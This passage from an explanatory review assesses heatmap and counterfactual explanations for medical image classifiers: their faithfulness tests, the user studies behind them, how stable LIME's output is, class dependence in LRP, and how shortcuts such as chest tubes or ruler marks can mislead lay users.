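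The results for masses, which can be tumours, were more encouraging. Confidence rose by 0.25 points for correct findings and fell by 0.15 for false ones. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a medical device implanted under the skin, for a mass. The counterfactual shrank the port, and the radiologists could see the mistake at once. This benefit depends partly on medical knowledge, because a lay user who saw the object shrink might not know that it was a port and could take the video as proof that the classifier had found a mass.

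One radiologist also suspected that the classifier was detecting collapsed lungs by looking for chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat the condition. A score for confidence can't record this insight into the classifier's behaviour, except perhaps as a lower rating.

### Understanding, stated trust and wrong answers

None of these studies included a standard prediction task or scored people's descriptions of how the classifier works. Knapic and colleagues came closest to measuring understanding when they asked people to spot wrong explanations, but people could pass that test by looking for blood. The diagnoses in the gut and skin studies measure how well people read the image. People may read it better with a good explanation, but also with a picture that has little to do with the classifier.

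The confidence ratings from Metta and colleagues, Ventura and colleagues, and the two radiologists all measure stated trust. They are more informative than the two trust statements in the X-ray experiment because the researchers could check them against whether the classifier was right. This comparison makes only a weak case for explanations. Lay people's confidence rose more for the wrong skin-lesion label than for the correct ones. The radiologists' confidence rose slightly more for correct findings, but the difference could be due to chance.

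More trust helps a patient only when the classifier is right, because a patient who gets a wrong answer is better off doubting it and seeing a doctor. The skin-lesion ratings can illustrate how these effects add up. Suppose an app classifies 100 lesions, 84 correctly and 16 wrongly, roughly the accuracy of the classifier that Metta and colleagues used. Suppose also that the non-experts' confidence ratings match the percentage of users who follow the app's answers, so that a rating of 77 means 77% follow the answer.

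| Users who follow the app, out of 100 | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| Wrong answer | 8.7 | 12.2 |

With explanations, about seven more people follow a correct answer and three to four more follow a wrong one. The explanations therefore do more good than harm only if the harm from following a wrong answer is less than about twice the benefit of following a correct one. The true ratio could be quite different, because the figures are based on a single misclassified image and people may not act as their stated confidence suggests.

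The harm also depends on the type of mistake. If the app classifies a harmless mole as melanoma, a person who follows it may have an unnecessary appointment and some days of worry, whereas if it misses a melanoma, they may delay treatment until the cancer has spread.

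## Whether the explanations are true to the classifier, and whether that matters to people

A lay user can misunderstand a classifier because the explanation is hard to read or because it is wrong. Faithfulness, also called correctness, is how well an explanation reflects the features the classifier used. Users can't check this, and researchers can't check it directly because they don't know which features a trained network relies on. Researchers have therefore developed indirect tests that need no participants.

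### Testing an explanation without people

One test, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the weights in the network's last layer with random numbers and recalculates the heatmap, then does the same for the layer below, and so on down. The network's answers soon become meaningless, so a heatmap that explained the original answers should change. If it stays nearly the same, it can't have depended on what those layers had learned. Passing the test proves little, since a method that produced random speckle would also pass. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) is a critique of using such tests to evaluate explanations.

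Another test is to hide the marked regions, starting with the highest-scoring one, and measure how fast the classifier's output falls. In the three-patch LIME example, hiding A and then B lowers the probability of pneumonia from 0.90 to 0.60 and then 0.20. Hiding C and then B gives 0.95 and 0.85, so LIME's ranking, with A first and C last, passes the test. But LIME also calculated its weights by hiding these patches, which biases the test in its favour. Baer and colleagues point out that the results of removal tests depend on how the tester alters the image, differ between predicted classes, and can vary between versions of the test.

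Researchers can also plant a known feature in the training data, check that the classifier uses it, and measure how much of the heatmap falls on it.

Many medical papers skip all of these tests. Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues reviewed 42 studies that used explanations for skin-lesion networks. In 18, the researchers used the explanation only to show that the classifier focused on the lesion. Nine included a numerical evaluation, and the most common one for heatmaps measured how many of the important pixels lay inside the lesion. This doesn't test faithfulness, because a classifier may rely on something outside the lesion, such as a ruler beside it.

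### Why some LRP heatmaps barely depend on the class

*When Explanations Lie* (2019), an earlier paper by Sixt and others, examined eight methods that pass relevance backwards through a network by modified rules. All of them except DeepLIFT, including LRP with the α1β0-rule, produced explanations that did not depend on the weights of the later layers. This is a serious problem because those layers combine the features into a decision.

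Under this rule, each unit divides its relevance among the units below it in shares that are never negative. The shares come from the forward pass, so they are the same whichever class the heatmap explains. Passing relevance down a layer is therefore a kind of averaging. Suppose every layer has two units. The left unit passes 70% of its relevance to the left unit below and 30% to the right one, while the right unit passes 40% to the left and 60% to the right. The heatmap for "pneumonia" starts with 90% of the relevance on the left unit, and the heatmap for "healthy" starts with 10% there.

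| Layers passed | Relevance on the left, explaining "pneumonia" | Relevance on the left, explaining "healthy" | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 80.0 |
| 1 | 67.0% | 43.0% | 24.0 |
| 2 | 60.1% | 52.9% | 7.2 |
| 3 | 58.0% | 55.9% | 2.2 |

After three layers, the two explanations are almost the same. Each step multiplies the relevance by a matrix of non-negative numbers, and the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. A rank-one matrix turns every input into the same pattern and changes only its strength. If the display then gives the strongest pixel full colour, the difference in strength also disappears.

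The z-rule doesn't average this way because its shares can be negative or exceed 100%. If the left unit passed on 200% and −100%, and the right unit did the reverse, one layer would increase the difference from 80 points to 240.

*When Explanations Lie* also covers the mix of rules from the X-ray experiment, with the z-rule in the fully connected layers and the α1β0-rule in the convolutional ones, but on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 rather than AlexNet. The original AlexNet has three fully connected layers, in which the z-rule can preserve differences between the classes, and only five convolutional layers, fewer than either of the other networks, so the averaging should affect it less. Each convolutional unit also passes relevance only to a small neighbourhood, so a difference between the left and right lung could survive even if the fine detail within each lung were the same for both classes. These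 are inferences from the networks' structure, which could be tested directly by calculating the heatmaps for both classes on the same X-ray and comparing them.

Weak dependence on the class would help explain why people predicted poorly with LRP, but it can't be the whole reason. LIME's weights reverse their signs between two classes, yet the counterfactual group outperformed the LIME group by about as much as it outperformed the LRP group.

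A heatmap that hardly depends on the class can still be useful. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that such heatmaps often barely change when the network's weights are randomised, yet have helped researchers detect spurious correlations. It explains that they show which input information the network used rather than how much each input contributed. On this reading, a highlighted label in the corner of an X-ray is a good reason to investigate, but the heatmap doesn't show which diagnosis the label supported.

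### Why LIME can give a different picture each time

LRP produces the same heatmap every time it runs on the same image. LIME hides random sets of image patches, so a second run can produce different weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists LIME among the methods whose choice of sampling distribution can make the explanation unstable.

A rough calculation shows when this would affect the picture. If each patch is hidden half the time, the standard error of its weight is about 2s/√n, where n is the number of altered copies and s is the typical error of LIME's simple model in estimating the classifier's output. This leaves out the penalty and the copies' unequal influence. With 1,000 copies and an s of 0.15, the standard error is about 0.009. A patch with a weight of 0.10 would stay near the top in every run. But if the fifth and sixth patches had true weights of 0.030 and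 0.025, their order would reverse in about 35% of runs, and a display of the top five would include the wrong patch. With 10,000 copies, the order would still reverse in about 12% of runs.

A patient who opened the same photograph twice in a skin app could therefore see two different explanations for the same answer. The developer could make the program reuse the same random numbers, but this would only hide the uncertainty. The explanation also varies with the choice of segmentation algorithm, which strongly changed the highlighted areas in the study by Schallner and colleagues. Using more altered copies of the image can't reduce that variation.

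### Whether a counterfactual shows the classifier or the generator

A counterfactual that changes the classifier's answer passes one test of faithfulness, because its changes to the image were together enough to produce a different answer. But some of those changes may come from the generator's training and have no effect on the classifier's answer, as could have happened with the cloudiness in the X-ray experiment.

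In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov, Beckers and colleagues object that methods for generating counterfactual images explain one black box with another. The viewer can't tell whether a change in the image reflects the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator has learned about realistic images, or a fault in the optimisation.

Their alternative uses no generator. For an image that the classifier labels healthy, it works as follows:

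1. It finds the most similar reference image that the classifier labels diseased.
2. It looks up a small set of pixels in that reference image that are enough to produce the "diseased" label when the program masks everything else. In the better-performing version, removing these pixels also changes the label.
3. It places a small rectangle over the corresponding location in the healthy image and shifts the pixels inside it, step by step, towards the brightness values in the set.
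4. It runs the classifier after each step, enlarges the rectangle if necessary, and stops when the label changes.

The researchers compared this method with GANterfactual and a diffusion model on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all labelled negative by the classifiers. The better version of the method changed the label of 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin images within strict limits on visible change. GANterfactual changed the label of most brain scans, but none of its images was within the cut-off for pixel-by-pixel distance from the original, even though 99% of pairs of different scans in the dataset are closer than that. Its counterfactuals also resembled each other much more than the original scans did, which suggests that it had learned to turn every scan into nearly the same picture.

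Defenders of generators could argue that this comparison put GANterfactual at a disadvantage. The researchers trained it with its default settings on parts of two datasets, one of 3,929 brain scans and one of 1,250 skin images, both smaller than the X-ray collection. They also judged success partly by closeness to the original image, which favours their own method because it stops as soon as the label changes, while GANterfactual exaggerates the change by design.

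A better argument for generators is that people need realistic images. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* argues that its method avoids the imperceptible changes of adversarial examples because it makes changes through a network trained to reproduce X-rays. Kelly and colleagues want to audit the classifier, so they don't require their edits to be medically plausible. An auditor may learn a lot from a slightly brighter rectangle that turns "healthy" into "tumour", but a patient would probably learn very little. Their method also sorts the borrowed brightness values and discards their arrangement, so it may show textures such as lung opacity poorly. They did not test it on chest X-rays or on people.

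Researchers can also tie the generator more closely to the classifier. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022) does this for chest X-rays with a method based on StyleEx, which builds the generator's internal description of images around the classifier. Radiologists helped judge whether the resulting changes were clinically relevant, but this isn't enough to establish faithfulness, because the classifier may ignore a clinically sensible change. A more convincing test would be to restore parts of a counterfactual to their original state and run the classifier again. If the classifier still gave the new label after a rib was restored, the change to the rib wasn't necessary for that label.

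### Why shortcuts make the difference important

A classifier learns a shortcut when it relies on something that accompanies a disease in the training images but isn't a sign of it. In the comparison by Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues, most of the heatmap methods marked coloured patches, gel bubbles and ruler marks around skin lesions. A method that groups image regions into concepts also ranked colour patches and skin hair among the most important concepts for harmless lesions. The evidence for chest X-rays is weaker and comes from the radiologist's suspicion that a classifier was detecting collapsed lungs by the chest tubes used to treat them. If so, the classifier could miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

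Suppose most pneumonia X-rays in a training set come from one hospital, which prints a letter in the corner of its images, and the classifier relies only on that letter. A generator trained on both classes learns that pneumonia images have cloudy lungs and a letter. Its discriminators train it to change both, although changing the letter alone would change the classifier's prediction. The viewer sees the lungs become clear, may not notice the change in the corner, and concludes that the classifier relies on the lungs.

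None of the main measures in the X-ray experiment would reveal this shortcut, because the flip rate, the predictions and the written descriptions could all score highly. A faithful heatmap would highlight the corner, and even someone who knows nothing about radiology might wonder why. A heatmap could therefore be more useful to a lay user for finding such a shortcut than a counterfactual that makes the classifier easier to predict.

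### How accurate a heatmap has to be

Baer and colleagues tested whether people are worse at predicting a classifier's output when its heatmaps are less faithful. Each of their 200 participants saw curves made of 200 points, each curve overlaid with a heatmap. A simulated AI assigned a curve to class A if it contained a particular peak and to class B if it contained a particular valley. The peak or valley covered 30 points at a random place, among many similar bumps that did not affect the class. A correct heatmap marked the right place, but participants still had to see whether the curve went up or down there.

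The researchers shifted the highlighting sideways so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the decisive feature, and assigned each participant to one of these levels. Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback and then 20 without.

| Share of highlighting on the decisive feature | Participants | Average correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
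| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Predictions were significantly worse when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues suggest that there is a threshold between 100% and 70%, because reducing correctness from 70% to 55% made no further difference. However, the 70% group scored only about four points above the 50% expected from guessing, so its score had little room to fall, which may explain the plateau.

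Even perfect heatmaps helped only some people. In the 100% group, the scores formed one cluster near chance and another well above it, and 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% right. Of these high scorers, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one, and two named none. Across all four groups, 23 participants described only the highlighting and no feature of the curve, much as people in the X-ray study named the coloured areas.

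Participants judged their own understanding poorly. At 55% heatmap correctness, their predictions were close to guessing, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at 100% correctness. Their ratings of the explanations correlated with their prediction scores only when the heatmaps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43). A lay user's satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a heatmap is faithful.

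As in the pneumonia task, the heatmaps showed only where the evidence was. People averaged only 69% with perfect heatmaps and simple peaks and valleys, so more faithful heatmaps alone probably wouldn't have brought the X-ray groups close to perfect predictions.

The percentages don't carry over to images. A heatmap that is 70% correct in this study has shifted sideways, whereas an LRP heatmap may be nearly the same for both classes, and a LIME display may swap one patch for another. Nobody knows how these errors compare with a sideways shift. People can also compensate for a bad heatmap when they recognise what is in the picture, as most can with blood or a dog. Baer and colleagues report that Colin and colleagues found no clear link between correctness scores and people's predictions on image tasks, and a negative link on some datasets. The methods Colin and colleagues compared also differed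 in appearance and complexity, which could have hidden an effect of correctness.

### Automatic scores for counterfactuals

Researchers also score counterfactuals automatically, for instance by how little they change the input. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven such scores with the opinions of 167 online participants. The 85 counterfactuals were tables of changed values about mushrooms, obesity or heart disease. One, for example, described a mushroom that would have been edible with a different odour. Participants rated whether each explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and whether the predicted class was accurate.

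Of the seven scores, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined ratings over all 85 counterfactuals, at 0.31. Despite its name, it measures whether the altered case lies closer to known examples of its new class than to those of any other class. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in size. The researchers also combined the scores in statistical models, but on average, every type of model they report results for predicted the ratings less well than always guessing the mean rating.

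The direction of the correlations is uncertain. The rating scale ran from 1 for "Definitely Yes" to 4 for "Definitely No", and the article doesn't mention reversing it. If the researchers used the ratings unreversed, a positive correlation would mean people liked higher-scoring explanations less. The study also had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, enough to detect large correlations but not moderate ones. Raters agreed poorly, which makes any correlation harder to find.

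These results don't show that faithfulness is unimportant to people. Every counterfactual in the study changed the classifier's answer. Only one of the seven scores comes close to testing faithfulness, by measuring how much of the classifier's most important information the counterfactual alters. The researchers also collected people's opinions but did not test what they had learned.

For images, the study is mainly a reason not to assume that people prefer the counterfactual closest to the original. Kelly and colleagues rank methods by closeness, but in the shoe study the counterfactuals were very close to the originals and didn't significantly improve predictions. Image scores such as SSIM measure different things from a count of changed table entries, so researchers would have to compare them directly with lay users' understanding.

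Such a study should also include a classifier that relies on a shortcut. The simulated AI in the study by Baer and colleagues was always right, so a heatmap that was correct about the AI was also correct about the task. They propose varying these two kinds of correctness separately. If an X-ray classifier relies on a letter in the corner of the image, a faithful heatmap would mark the letter, while an unfaithful one might mark the lungs and could well be more convincing to a lay user.
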